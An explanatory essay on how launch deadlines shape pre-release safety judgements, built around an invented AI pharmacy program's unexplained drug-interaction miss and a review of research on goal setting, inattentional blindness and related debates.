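# How Goals, Deadlines and Launch Targets Affect Judgements of Safety Before a Product Release

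## Launch targets, deadlines and the decision that a product is safe enough

Before a company releases a product that could hurt someone, people inside the company, and sometimes a regulator, have to judge that it is safe enough. They often do this with a launch target in mind, a stated date or milestone by which the company intends to release the product. Psychologists, management scholars, accident investigators and economists have studied how such targets affect the judgement, and they disagree about whether people under a deadline notice fewer problems or notice them and choose to go ahead anyway. This matters in practice because a reminder to look harder won't help a team that has already seen the problems and decided to ship.

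This section and later ones use an invented case. A company makes an AI program that reads prescriptions in pharmacies and flags dangerous combinations of drugs. In mid-January the company announced that the program would go on sale on 1 May. The team had told management that the work would take about twenty weeks, but the announced date left them fifteen. It is now 22 April, nine days before the release. Of the team's twelve safety tests, eight have gone well, three have not started, and one has produced an odd result.

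In that test the team gave the program 500 prescriptions, each with a drug combination it should flag. It flagged 499. The one it missed paired warfarin, a blood thinner, with fluconazole, an antifungal drug that strengthens warfarin's effect and can lead to serious bleeding. The test lead ran the same prescription ten more times, and the program flagged it every time. Nobody knows why the program missed it the first time. She thinks finding out would take two to three weeks.

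### From the test list to the release gate

The launch date starts to affect the decision when the team chooses its tests, months before anyone talks about rushing. With twenty weeks, the team might have run the program silently alongside working pharmacists for two months and compared its flags with theirs. It has only fifteen, so it reuses the tests from the company's previous product instead. No report lists the failures that the abandoned test would have found, so the loss goes unnoticed. The team also has to choose a pass mark. In *Goals Gone Wild*, a critique of goal setting in management, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) advise managers to spell out acceptable levels of risk when they set a goal. This team's plan requires the program to flag dangerous combinations but sets no limit on misses, so people must now decide whether 499 out of 500 is a pass when they already know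 both the score and the launch date.

Testing usually comes last, so every earlier delay reduces the time left for it. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on software teams, points out that quality assurance falls just before the most critical deadlines. In the example, the programmers finished two weeks late but the release date did not move, so the test window, the time between evaluators' first access to a product and the release decision, shrank from five weeks to three. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluators of AI models usually lack time in a window that short to design new methods, adapt old ones, build the special software that a test may need, and re-run tests that failed. They can still find obvious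 faults and record a list of passes, but to an outsider that list looks much like the results of thorough testing.

Someone then has to interpret the odd result. Ten clean repeats make it unlikely that the program misses this prescription most of the time, but they are weak evidence against a rarer fault. If the program misses it in 1% of attempts, the chance of ten clean repeats is still about 90% (0.99 to the power of 10). The test lead would need roughly 300 clean repeats before a 1% miss rate became implausible, since the chance of that many would be about 5% (0.99 to the power of 300). A pharmacist needs ten minutes to grade each repeat, so grading 300 would take fifty hours, nearly all the working time that one pharmacist has left before the release.

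Under a design guideline from the NASA Office of Logic Design, engineers in such cases first establish the bounds of worst-case behaviour, then analyse the performance and safety of the whole system. They may relax the original requirement or write a waiver, which is formal permission to proceed despite the departure, only after this analysis and only if they can prove that safety is acceptable. Good reasons for a waiver include a wrong assumption in the original analysis or a requirement that was tighter than necessary. With nine days left, it is tempting to decide on the waiver first and then look for a reason, such as that the test was stricter than real use. That might be true of the pharmacy program, but the team has no analysis to show it.

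The people deciding on the release will read a summary instead of the test logs, and the test lead has an afternoon to write it. She could accurately write either that the program once missed a combination that can kill, for reasons nobody understands, or that it passed 499 of 500 cases and the single miss did not recur in ten repeats. A writer may drop qualifications because they take time to get right or because she wants the release to go ahead, and the summary may look the same either way.

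The summary goes to the release gate, a formal point at which someone with authority decides whether a product may go forward. On 30 April the head of product could release the program, postpone it, release it with warfarin prescriptions excluded, or start with a handful of pharmacies. The last two options take preparation, and if nobody has done it by then, only release and postponement remain. *Schedule or Event Driven?* (Husband, 2014), an article for people who run US defence purchasing programmes, starts from the point that they know their planning should be "event-driven". In an event-driven programme, the product goes forward when the team has met a stated condition, such as explaining every missed combination, rather than when a set date arrives, as in a schedule-driven one. A programme that is formally event-driven can still be schedule-driven in practice if everyone involved in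 the decision already knows that the product will be approved.

### Goals, pressure, anomalies and near misses

Researchers who study goal setting distinguish performance goals, where people try to reach a set result, from learning goals, where they try to find something out or master a method. "Ship by 1 May" is a performance goal, and "Identify five ways the program can miss a dangerous combination" is a learning goal. The warfarin miss is an obstacle to meeting the shipping date, but it counts as the first of the five failures that the learning goal calls for.

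A deadline is the date by which someone must finish a piece of work. It need not create pressure, as when a team has thirty weeks to do ten weeks of work. Schedule pressure is the demand to finish by a date that leaves less time than people think the work needs. Kuutila and colleagues report two kinds of definition in software research. Under the first, a person is under pressure when time seems scarce for what the task demands. The second defines pressure as the estimated time minus the time the customer has allowed, divided by the estimate. With management in the customer's place, the pharmacy team's figure is (20 − 15) / 20, or 25%. The two measures can disagree, since a practised team may stay calm at 25% and a new one may panic at 5%. This difference matters because pressure affects people's attention only if they feel it, whereas losing weeks reduces the number of tests whether or not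 anyone feels hurried.

An anomaly is an observation that departs from what the design or the tests led people to expect. In its *anomaly* entry, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopts an international engineering definition that covers departures from specifications, design documents and standards, and also from someone's perceptions or experiences. By that last criterion, an occasional unexplained miss is no longer an anomaly once people come to expect it, even though the program behaves exactly as before. A written specification gives some protection, provided nobody rewrites it to allow the misses.

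A near miss could have ended in harm, but chance played a role in averting failure (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008, *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*). Suppose that in March, during a trial in one pharmacy, the program let a dangerous prescription through, and the pharmacist stopped it because she happened to know the patient. The team could interpret this as a failure that luck concealed, or as a success for the human check, since the patient was unharmed. The warfarin miss in April was an anomaly but not a near miss, because the prescription was a test and no patient could have been harmed.

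Risk perception is a person's judgement of how dangerous something is. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish this felt risk from the risk a statistician would calculate, and one may change without the other. For example, ten clean repeats can make a team feel much safer while barely changing the calculated risk. The psychologist Weber (2003) argues in *Origins and Functions of Perceptions of Risk* that perceived risk often works as a signal to take protective action. If so, pressure that weakens a team's sense of risk also removes the signal to act, and nobody asks for the other 290 repeats.

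### Seeing less, accepting more, and saying what one does not believe

Suppose the test lead signs a statement that the program is safe enough. She may have been too busy that month to see why the warfarin result mattered. She may have fully understood it and decided that the risk was worth taking. Or she may have signed even though she thinks the program is unsafe. Writers on rushed releases often describe all three with words like "complacency" or "cutting corners", but each needs a different response.

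A formula from research on risk-taking separates seeing less from accepting more. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, write a person's preference for a risky option X as:

Preference(X) = a × Expected Benefit(X) + b × Perceived Risk(X) + c

Here a and b are the weights the person gives to benefit and risk, and c is a constant. For someone who dislikes risk, b is negative. In an invented example, the test lead rates the benefit of releasing on 1 May at 6 and the risk at 4. If a is 1, b is −2 and c is 0, each unit of risk cancels two units of benefit. Her preference is then 6 − 8 = −2, so she wants to wait.

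The launch target could change her mind by lowering the risk she perceives from 4 to 2, which gives 6 − 4 = +2. It could also leave her perception at 4 but weaken her aversion to risk, so that b becomes −1 and the sum is again 6 − 4 = +2. She signs in both cases with the same strength of preference, so an onlooker could not tell which had happened. The target could also change the benefit term. A public date makes lateness embarrassing and expensive, and if that raises the benefit of releasing on time from 6 to 10, the result is 10 − 8 = +2, with no change in her perception of the risk or her aversion to it. She then accepts more risk because she gets more in return, which is ordinary reasoning, whether or not the company should have raised the stakes.

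Weber and colleagues note that the source of a preference doesn't matter for predicting what people will do. It does matter to anyone who wants to change their behaviour. If haste has made a test lead less aware of a danger, a colleague who is new to the work may help her see it. That colleague will be of little help if she already sees the danger and accepts it. The company would then have to change the consequences she faces for a delay, or give the decision to someone else.

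The formula describes what a person prefers, so it does not cover signing against one's belief. The test lead might still be at −2 and sign because her manager expects it. A judgement is sincere if the person making it believes it, regardless of whether the evidence supports it or it proves correct. Offering the test lead two more weeks of testing, with no downside for anyone, would help show why she signed. If she sees no real danger, she will have little use for the extra time. If she accepted the danger to meet the date, she will gladly take it. She will also take it if she signed against her belief, but then her private estimate of the risk will differ from the one in her summary. In a real company these cases mix, since an engineer may see the danger, a manager may accept it, and a director may never hear of it.

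### Four explanations and the facts that divide them

Ordóñez and colleagues argue, as part of a wider case against goal setting, that a specific and demanding goal narrows people's attention so much that they overlook whatever does not serve it. The test lead can have the warfarin miss on her screen and not recognise it as a warning. Defenders of goal setting hold that specific goals and fixed dates do far more good than harm, and that the trouble comes from setting the wrong ones. In their view, the same concentration would have worked in favour of safety if the company had asked the team to find the program's failures as well as to ship it. Others see a knowing trade-off, in which people understand the risk well enough but judge, perhaps badly, that the benefits of more testing don't justify the drawbacks, including a missed launch date. On the organizational view, a group under schedule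 pressure gradually comes to treat its earlier exceptions as normal practice, so nobody has to overlook anything or gamble. By the fourth or fifth release, the company's engineers routinely count one unexplained miss followed by ten clean repeats as a pass.

These views overlap, and a single release might support more than one of them. They differ on questions of fact, starting with whether launch targets raise people's tolerance of risk and anomalies. If people with a deadline and people without one judged the same odd result alike, that would be evidence against the claim about attention. It would be weaker evidence against the organizational view, which concerns habits that build up over many releases and might not show in a single session. If the two groups judged the result differently, it would still be unclear which part of the formula had changed.

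It also matters whether products approved close to a deadline turn out less safe. Injuries, recalls and withdrawals after release are useful evidence because they do not depend on what anyone remembers thinking. If these products do no more harm than others, the deadline may only have ended a delay that was protecting nobody. Extra harm would weaken the case for fixed dates, but it would not rule out a knowing trade-off, because a team can foresee some harm and still think an earlier release is worth it for the patients who benefit in the meantime.

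Outsiders will find it hardest to tell whether the people who declare a product safe enough believe it. If the test lead's attention has narrowed, or her organization's sense of what is normal has shifted, she believes what she signs and an accident would astonish her. If she knowingly accepted a risk to meet the launch target, she should be able to name it when asked in private, and her notes and e-mails from the weeks before the release may show that she knew about it.

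## The view that goals and deadlines narrow what people notice

The best-known statement of the attention view is *Goals Gone Wild*. Ordóñez and colleagues accept that, across hundreds of experiments, people with a specific and challenging goal outperformed people told only to do their best. But they argue that the same features that make goals effective also cause harm.

A specific goal improves performance by concentrating attention, which leaves less for anything outside the goal. A challenging goal makes people work harder to close the gap between what they have achieved and what they ought to achieve, but that gap also gives them a reason to gamble or cheat. A near deadline gets work moving but draws effort away from work whose benefits come later. In one comparison that Ordóñez and colleagues cite, companies that often issued quarterly earnings reports met analysts' expectations more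 reliably than other companies but invested less in research and development.

### Six side effects and a warning label

In the published article, Ordóñez and colleagues list six side effects of goal setting: it leads people to neglect whatever the goal leaves out, distorts their attitude to risk, encourages unethical behaviour, inhibits learning, damages an organization's culture, and weakens people's interest in the work for its own sake. A launch date could have all six effects on the pharmacy team, but only the neglect and, to some extent, the loss of learning concern what people notice.

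Neglect can start when a manager measures the wrong thing. In *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), a reply to their critics, Ordóñez and colleagues describe how General Motors, which had 28.2% of the US car and light truck market in 2002, set out to reach 29%. Executives wore pins with the number 29, and the company pushed sales with interest-free loans while losing money on each vehicle. Ordóñez and colleagues concede that such anecdotes can't prove a cause.

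People may also stop trying once they reach a goal. A salesperson who has met her monthly quota may stop selling for the rest of the month, and a team with twelve safety tests on its list may stop looking for faults after the twelfth. When people have several goals, they tend to concentrate on one, and they are more likely to choose one that is easy to measure. Everyone at the pharmacy company will know on 1 May whether the program shipped, but it could take months to learn how safe it is.

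Ordóñez and colleagues therefore want managers to treat goals like a prescription drug, and they supply a warning label with ten questions.

| Question on the label | Advice that goes with it |
|---|---|
| Are the goals too specific? | Include every component that matters, such as quality as well as quantity |
| Are they too challenging? | Provide training, and avoid harsh punishment for falling short |
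| Who sets them? | People commit more to goals they help to set, but may choose easy ones |
| Is the time horizon right? | Don't let short-term effort damage long-term results |
| How might they affect risk taking? | State what level of risk is acceptable |
| How might they encourage unethical behaviour? | Use several safeguards, including oversight and leaders' own example |
| Can they fit individual abilities and stay fair? | Use common standards that allow for individual variation |
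| How will they affect the culture? | Consider team goals where cooperation is essential |
| Do people already find the work motivating? | Find out first, since goals can weaken that motivation |
| Does the organization need a performance goal or a learning goal? | Consider learning goals in complex, changing conditions |

"Ship by 1 May" does badly on this list because it leaves out safety, management set it despite the team's own estimate, and it is a performance goal for a product whose failures nobody yet understands. It is unclear whether the label would have helped. Ordóñez and colleagues report no trial of it, although they criticize the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the main defenders of goal setting, for proposing remedies that are often untested.

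### How a goal could shut other things out

The oldest explanation involves arousal, the state of activation that comes with fear, hunger or excitement. Easterbrook (1959), in *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior*, reviewed about sixty earlier studies of subjects ranging from hungry rats to people typing copy or sending telegraph messages. Easterbrook's principle is that as arousal rises, animals and people use a narrower range of cues, the pieces of information that guide what they do. They stop using peripheral cues first, while their use of central ones holds up or improves. In this account, arousal changes how capacity is distributed but not the total amount.

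Performance then depends on whether the task needed the cues that people stopped noticing. Mild pressure may help the test lead by making her ignore messages about the office move. Under more pressure, she may also miss a pharmacist's remark that the program's flags sometimes appear late. Meanwhile, her work on the twelve tests could get faster and more accurate, so the checking would seem to her to be going well. This is the attention view's best explanation of why a hurried team can sincerely believe in its own tests. But it applies only when people feel pressure, so it explains little about a team that works calmly towards a date. The 1959 article synthesises earlier research and reports no new experiment, and much of the evidence comes from simple tasks.

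Goal shielding, in which pursuing one goal suppresses others, does not require emotion. In *Forgetting all else*, Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski (2002) ran six studies and found that alternative goals came to mind less easily when a goal people were committed to became active. This shielding also helped people pursue and reach the goal, so it should not be regarded as a defect. People suppressed an alternative more if it served the same larger purpose as the main goal, and less if it helped them attain the main goal.

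If those two findings carry over to product teams, the goal of completing the twelve planned tests may crowd out the search for faults that nobody planned for, because both serve the purpose of a safe program. It may crowd out unrelated goals, such as the test lead's weekend plans, less. The company could change this with a rule that nothing ships until the team has explained every miss. Explaining the warfarin result would then be a step towards meeting the 1 May date, so the test lead should find it easier to keep in mind.

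Shielding a goal from distraction can make people miss other signals within seconds. Goschke and Dreisbach's *Conflict-Triggered Goal Shielding* describes an experiment in Dresden in which 40 students responded to arrows on a screen, half of them to each arrow's direction and half to its location. The students also had to press the space bar whenever they saw a rare cue, such as any arrow that pointed down, which appeared six times in every block of 204 trials. They missed the cue more often when the arrow's direction and location conflicted, as when a downward arrow appeared at the top. The effect was much larger when the cue involved the feature they had to ignore in the main task. The students knew about the cue and had been told to watch for it, so it was more like a checklist item than a surprise.

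How much people notice may also depend on the stage of a project. Fujita, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) compared people who were still weighing up a decision with people who had moved on to carrying one out. Both groups did a computer task during which irrelevant words appeared. In three experiments, those still deliberating recognized more of the words afterwards. A public launch date pushes a team towards carrying out a decision, because whether to release in May appears settled and only how to do it remains open. However, remembering irrelevant words is very different from reviewing a product's safety.

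Most of this research concerns individuals, but some examines groups. In work on group discussion from the early 1990s, Karau and Kelly proposed that a group short of time attends mainly to the features of its task that seem most important for finishing. This can improve or harm the result, depending on whether those features are enough to do the task well. Gersick (1988) followed eight project teams from their first meeting to their deadline. Each settled on an approach almost at once and kept to it until about halfway, when it dropped old patterns, took in outside views and adopted a new plan for the remaining time. The pharmacy team's halfway point fell around 9 March. The warfarin miss came six weeks later, when a team that behaved like Gersick's would have been carrying out its second plan and would no longer have been open to changing it. Gersick's sample was small, but it consisted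 of real teams with real deadlines, which is rare in this literature.

### What people miss when they are busy

Ordóñez and colleagues rely on a demonstration of inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something unexpected and fully visible while attending to something else. In *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) showed observers a 75-second video of two teams, one in white and one in black, passing basketballs. The observers counted one team's passes or, in a harder version, kept separate counts of its bounce passes and aerial passes. After about 45 seconds, a woman either carrying an open umbrella or wearing a gorilla suit walked through the players for five seconds. Of the 192 observers in the analysis, 46% did not notice her.

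The comparison between the two counting tasks matters more for judging the effect of a deadline than the overall figure does. The intruder was spotted by 64% of observers doing the easy count and 45% of those doing the hard one, which fits the idea that a more demanding goal leaves less attention for other things. But most of that gap came from videos in which the experimenters had superimposed transparent images of the players. In those videos, the share who noticed fell from 56% to 27%. In ordinary footage it fell only from 71% to 62%, and with 48 observers in each group, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

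Observers were also more likely to notice the gorilla when its colour matched the team they were following. The gorilla was black, and 58% of those following the black team saw it, compared with 27% of those following the white team. By analogy, people looking for missed drug combinations would probably spot another one but could miss a different kind of fault. Observers who counted poorly were not much more likely to notice the gorilla, so those who saw it had not simply neglected their job.

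*Goals Gone Wild* somewhat overstates this study by saying that most participants missed a gorilla that stops and pounds its chest. Simons and Chabris showed that version to only twelve people, and six of them noticed the gorilla. The researchers varied the difficulty of the task, but they did not give anyone a harder target or a closer deadline. The study shows that people paying attention to one thing can miss another, but not that a launch target has this effect.

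Trained professionals miss things too. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The last case contained an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 83% of the radiologists did not report it. Eye tracking showed that most of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked right at it.

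Radiologists have no professional reason to look for a gorilla in a lung, though. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) describe a more realistic test in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of 14 papers. Fifty radiologists searched scans for nodules, and the final scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three of them failed to report the breast mass and 15 failed to report the lymph nodes. In another of the reviewed studies, surgeons and surgical trainees watched a video of an operation, and some also had to count the movements of two instruments. Only 8% of those who counted noticed a swab at the edge of the picture, compared with 47% of those who only watched. About 90% of each group noticed a suture in the centre. This is close to what Easterbrook would predict, although the load came from counting and not from emotion.

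### Experiments with goals and hurry

According to Ordóñez and colleagues, Staw and Boettger (1990) asked students to proofread a paragraph containing grammatical mistakes and blatant errors of content, supposedly for a brochure promoting the business college. Some students were told to correct the grammar, some to correct the content, and the rest to do their best. Those told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds of error. This is the closest laboratory parallel to a team whose plan specifies twelve tests, because the errors students neglected were in the same paragraph as the ones they were told to correct and mattered just as much to the supposed reader. Ordóñez and colleagues report the direction of the result but not the number of students or the size of the difference.

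They also describe Gilliland and Landis (1992), who gave people both a quantity goal and a quality goal in a stock-picking task. When both goals were difficult, people sacrificed quality to meet the quantity goal. The quantity goal may have drawn their attention away from quality, or they may have realized they couldn't reach both goals and knowingly chosen the easier one. The number of stocks they picked and how well they picked them would be the same either way, so this experiment, too, fits both explanations equally well.

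Hurry produces the same ambiguity. Darley and Batson (1973) sent theology students across the Princeton campus to give a short talk. Some believed they had time to spare, some that they were just on time, and some that they were already late. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway who coughed and groaned. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those who were on time and 10% of those who were late. The analysis included only 40 students, and the 10% figure represents one student out of ten.

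When interviewed afterwards, nearly all the students mentioned the man as someone who might have needed help. Some seemed not to have realised this as they walked past, which supports the attention view. Others arrived anxious and upset, and Darley and Batson thought these students had seen the problem but felt torn between helping the stranger and being on time for the experimenter, who was counting on them. The deadline seems to have made some students notice less and others knowingly walk on. The interviews suggested this difference, which the percentages alone cannot show.

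### Which findings hold up

Inattentional blindness itself is well established. Versions of the basketball task go back to the 1970s, and Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, ran five experiments with about 25,000 people. In the first, a red line appeared unexpectedly while people judged the arms of a cross, and 28.6% said afterwards that they had noticed nothing unusual. The result for radiologists comes from a study of 24 people, but Hults and colleagues describe a much larger survey in which only 34 of 699 anaesthetists and trainees mentioned a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray. They were responding to an open invitation to comment at the end of an online survey, so some may have seen the gorilla and said nothing.

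The firmest finding in this field is that busy people miss things. The claim that a target or deadline makes them miss more has much weaker support. Of the studies that deal most directly with goals and hurry, Darley and Batson's used very small groups. Ordóñez and colleagues cite no replication of the proofreading or stock-picking experiments, and they describe Staw and Boettger's study as one of relatively few to directly challenge the conventional view of goals.

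Nartker and colleagues also found evidence that some people who report noticing nothing did see something. They told everyone who had denied noticing anything that there had been a red line, and asked which side it was on. Guessing would give 50% correct, but these people got 63.6%. About 27% of them may have known the answer while the rest guessed (27% plus half of the remaining 73%), but it is equally possible that many of them had a faint impression.

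In a later experiment some people saw no extra object at all, which allowed the researchers to measure how readily people say yes. Of those who saw an object, 71% said they had noticed something, and so did about 7% of those who saw none. The standard measure of bias is

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Here the sum is −½ × (0.55 − 1.45) = 0.45. A score of zero would mean no leaning either way, and a positive one means that people prefer to say no. They may have doubted what they saw, or worried that a yes would suggest they had not been concentrating on their task. An engineer who says after an accident that she noticed nothing has far stronger reasons to lean that way. Her denial is weak evidence of narrowed attention, even if she is honest.

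### From a short task to a product team

Participants in these experiments work alone for minutes on a single assignment, while the pharmacy team has fifteen weeks, several people and a written test plan. Some of these differences make the team safer than the experiments suggest, but the warfarin miss raises a more basic problem for the attention view. Hults and colleagues insist that a study tests inattentional blindness only if the object is entirely unexpected and has nothing to do with the main task. The test lead designed her test to catch missed combinations, so the miss was neither entirely unexpected nor unrelated to her task. She also noticed it and ran the prescription ten more times.

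The gorilla studies would apply better to a fault that no test covers. Suppose that in eleven of the 500 runs the program raised its flag half a minute late, after a busy pharmacist would have handed over the drugs. The score sheet records only whether the program flagged or missed the problem, so all eleven count as passes. The logs show the delay, but nobody has a reason to check the times. The attention view can explain the warfarin result only if the test lead saw the miss but did not think of what it meant for patients. Goal shielding could cause that, and so could whatever delayed the thoughts of Darley and Batson's late students. There is much less evidence for this explanation than for the finding that people overlook unexpected things, as in the gorilla studies.

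Having weeks instead of seconds should help people notice problems, because they can go back to a log file, but it helps less if everyone goes back with the same purpose. Hults and colleagues mention a patient in whom a 15-centimetre piece of catheter went unnoticed for 12 years, although doctors had several chances to see it in X-rays and CT scans. Commitment also builds over weeks in a way it can't during a short experiment. If Shah and colleagues are right that shielding depends on how committed people are, laboratory results may understate how strongly it affects a team in its fourth month.

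Extra reviewers help more when they look for different things. If five reviewers work independently and each has a 50% chance of missing a fault, the chance that all five miss it is about 3% (0.5 to the power of 5). If all five are counting something else, and each misses the fault as often as the busy surgeons missed the swab (92% of the time), that chance rises to about 66%. Where blindness does cause errors, Hults and colleagues suggest adding reviewers with different goals or expectations.

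Hiring people with higher cognitive ability is a less promising remedy, because a meta-analysis of 38 articles, cited by Hults and colleagues, found little connection between standard measures of that ability and noticing the unexpected. The evidence on experience is mixed. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023) cites the finding that skilled basketball players also notice the gorilla more often than novices do, but its own thesis is that expertise can increase inattentional blindness.

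A written checklist is the team's best protection because it tells people which faults to look for. Hults and colleagues describe a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Specialists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60. The pharmacy team would probably find the late flags within an hour if its list included "check how long each flag takes", but somebody would have to think of adding that line first.

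A checklist can also become a narrow goal. Staw and Boettger's students with a grammar goal had, in effect, a one-item checklist. Ordóñez and colleagues cite a similar argument that US pollution standards too often lead companies to focus on the measurable limit and lose sight of the environment it is meant to protect. A team that has completed a twelve-item checklist may feel more certain about the program than a team with no list, and see less reason to read the logs.

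The strength of these effects in a real company is unknown, as critics of goal setting acknowledge. In their 2009 reply, Ordóñez and colleagues, who describe themselves as mainly laboratory researchers, call laboratories "weak instruments" for measuring the size of an effect in a real setting, because experimenters control how strongly they apply the cause. They apply the same criticism to the evidence in favour of goals. A typical goal-setting experiment gives people one simple task and measures how much of it they complete, which leaves them almost nothing else to neglect.

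## The defence of specific goals and fixed dates

Ordóñez and colleagues aimed much of their criticism at goal-setting theory, which Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed from the late 1960s onwards. Locke and Latham hold that people perform better with a specific, difficult goal than with a vague or easy one, if certain conditions are met. They can accept that a goal narrows attention and still argue that the harm comes from choosing the wrong goal.

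### How a goal improves performance

Locke and Latham describe four effects of goals. A goal directs people towards work that serves it and away from work that does not. People try harder when the goal is harder, and they persist until they reach it. A goal can also prompt them to find a better method. *Learning versus performance goals* (Seijts and Latham, 2005) describes truck drivers at the forestry company Weyerhaeuser who received a target for daily trips from the logging site to the mill. The target prompted them to coordinate by radio, which they already knew how to use, so that a truck would always be there when logs were ready to load.

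Locke and Latham's 2002 review, *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation*, cites several meta-analyses in which people with specific, difficult goals outperformed people told to do their best. The average difference was 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a goal did better than 66% to 79% of those without one. *Unique Effects of Setting Goals on Behavior Change* (Epton, Currie and Armitage, 2017) pooled 384 effects from 141 papers and found a smaller difference of 0.34 standard deviations, which puts the average person with a goal ahead of about 63% of those without one. This is still a useful gain, since setting a goal takes little effort.

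The conditions are that people are committed to the goal, are able to reach it, get feedback on their progress and have no conflicting goal. As a goal for safety work, "Ship by 1 May" fails most of these, so Locke and Latham could reject it without changing their theory. The pharmacy team estimated that it needed twenty weeks and has fifteen. It knows every day how many tests remain, but it gets almost no feedback about faults it hasn't found, and each fault it does find makes the date harder to meet.

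### The 2009 exchange

In *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?*, Locke and Latham (2009) accused their critics of relying on anecdotes, citing sources selectively and blaming goals for harm that had other causes. CBS News covered the bad-tempered dispute in *When Academics Go Wild*, which quoted Locke and Latham's advice that the critics stop acting as "reporters with an axe to grind".

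The story of the Ford Pinto shows that the complaint about anecdotes has some force. Ordóñez and colleagues write that Ford's Lee Iacocca demanded a car weighing under 2,000 pounds and costing under $2,000 for 1970, that managers signed off on safety checks nobody had performed, and that executives later calculated that lawsuits over fires would cost less than a repair. We can't observe what Ford would have done without the goal. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz also pointed out, in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), that the famous cost calculation concerned fires after rollovers in American vehicles generally, not rear-end collisions in the Pinto.

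Ordóñez and colleagues replied that anecdotes can still help researchers decide what to investigate. They compared the case with Vioxx, an arthritis drug that US regulators approved in 1999. Merck, its maker, soon heard of patients who had suffered heart attacks, but many people have heart attacks for other reasons. The company kept promoting the drug until withdrawing it in 2004, by which time US pharmacists had filled more than 80 million prescriptions. The comparison justifies investigating reported events, including the warfarin miss, but does not prove what caused them.

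The critics answered the charge of selective citation by saying that they had never intended another full review and had cited experiments as well as stories. One of those experiments, by Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), found that people with a specific, challenging goal were more likely to misreport their performance, especially if they had just missed the goal. Locke and Latham responded, "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?" The critics agreed that it wasn't, and said that few goal-setting experiments give people a chance to cheat. That is a good answer, because studies in which nobody could cheat can't show how often goals lead to cheating. If the pass mark were 500 out of 500, the pharmacy team's 499 would put it just short of its goal, where the 2004 experiment found misreporting especially likely.

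The argument about causes is harder to settle. In the early 1990s the retailer Sears gave its car repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and they overcharged customers and did unnecessary repairs. A defender can say that Sears chose the wrong goal, or that a company with stronger ethics would not have had the problem. The critics accept that an organization's culture influences the effects of its goals, but they think goals also change the culture. And if defenders treat every harmful goal as badly chosen, no amount of harm can count as evidence against goal setting. Researchers could test whether managers who follow Locke and Latham's advice choose better goals.

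Both sides gave ground, though neither emphasised it. Locke and Latham said they had been among the first to warn managers of the dangers. According to Brain Blogger's *Goal Setting* (2010), their 2006 paper on the subject warned that people who reach a hard goal may be given an impossible one the next year. Latham had gone further in 2005, when he and Seijts used an anecdote about the telecoms company Lucent. They blamed unreachable goals for the company misleading the public, and cited Schweitzer's cheating experiment in support. Latham had therefore already accepted the critics' main experimental finding on dishonesty.

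The critics conceded that they could not yet say when managers should use goals and when to abandon them, so their warning offers little practical guidance to a company choosing a launch date. Latham and Locke replied again that August in *Science and Ethics: What Should Count as Evidence Against the Use of Goal Setting?* (2009). By then both sides accepted that goals improve what they measure and can sometimes do harm. They still disagreed about how common and how serious the harm is, and neither had field data that could settle the question.

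### A goal for the neglected aim

The defence's most constructive claim is that if people neglect safety because their goal leaves it out, managers should give them a safety goal.

Workplace studies support the use of specific goals. Komaki, Barwick and Scott (1978) observed workers in two departments of a bakery for 25 weeks and recorded how often they worked safely. The researchers showed workers which practices were safe and unsafe, suggested a target of 90%, and posted each department's score on a graph. Safe behaviour rose from 70% to 96% in one department and from 78% to 99% in the other. The departments started the programme at different times, and each improved only after its own start, so an outside event is an unlikely explanation. When the researchers stopped the feedback, the scores fell to 71% and 72%.

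That relapse suggests that feedback caused much of the improvement. Reber and Wallin (1984) introduced training, then goals, then feedback at a farm machinery plant. Safe behaviour improved at each step, and it improved most when feedback was added. A company that names safety as a goal in its launch plan but never reports a safety score can expect little benefit from that goal.

Who sets a goal may affect whether its benefits spread to other behaviour. Ludwig and Geller (1997) studied pizza delivery drivers whose goal was to come to a complete stop at junctions. Drivers stopped more often whether they had helped to set the goal or received it from a manager. Only those who had helped to set it also used their turn signals and seat belts more, which the goal did not cover. This fits poorly with a simple version of the attention view, in which attention to one safe practice crowds out others.

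Production goals do not necessarily make work more dangerous either. Latham (2001) recalls a survey that linked goal setting with output per hour in pulpwood logging. In a later experiment with twenty crews, Latham and Kinne (1974) recorded both injuries and output for twelve weeks. They reported that goals increased production and reduced absence, but reported no effect on injuries. Serious injuries are rare, so an experiment this small and short could have missed a substantial change in either direction.

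The pharmacy company would find it harder to set a safety goal than the bakery did. An observer can see whether a worker is lifting a tray safely, but nobody can count the undiscovered faults in a program. The company can count completed tests or explained misses, but these are only proxies for safety. People may also put the launch date ahead of a safety goal, as participants in the stock-picking experiment put quantity ahead of quality.

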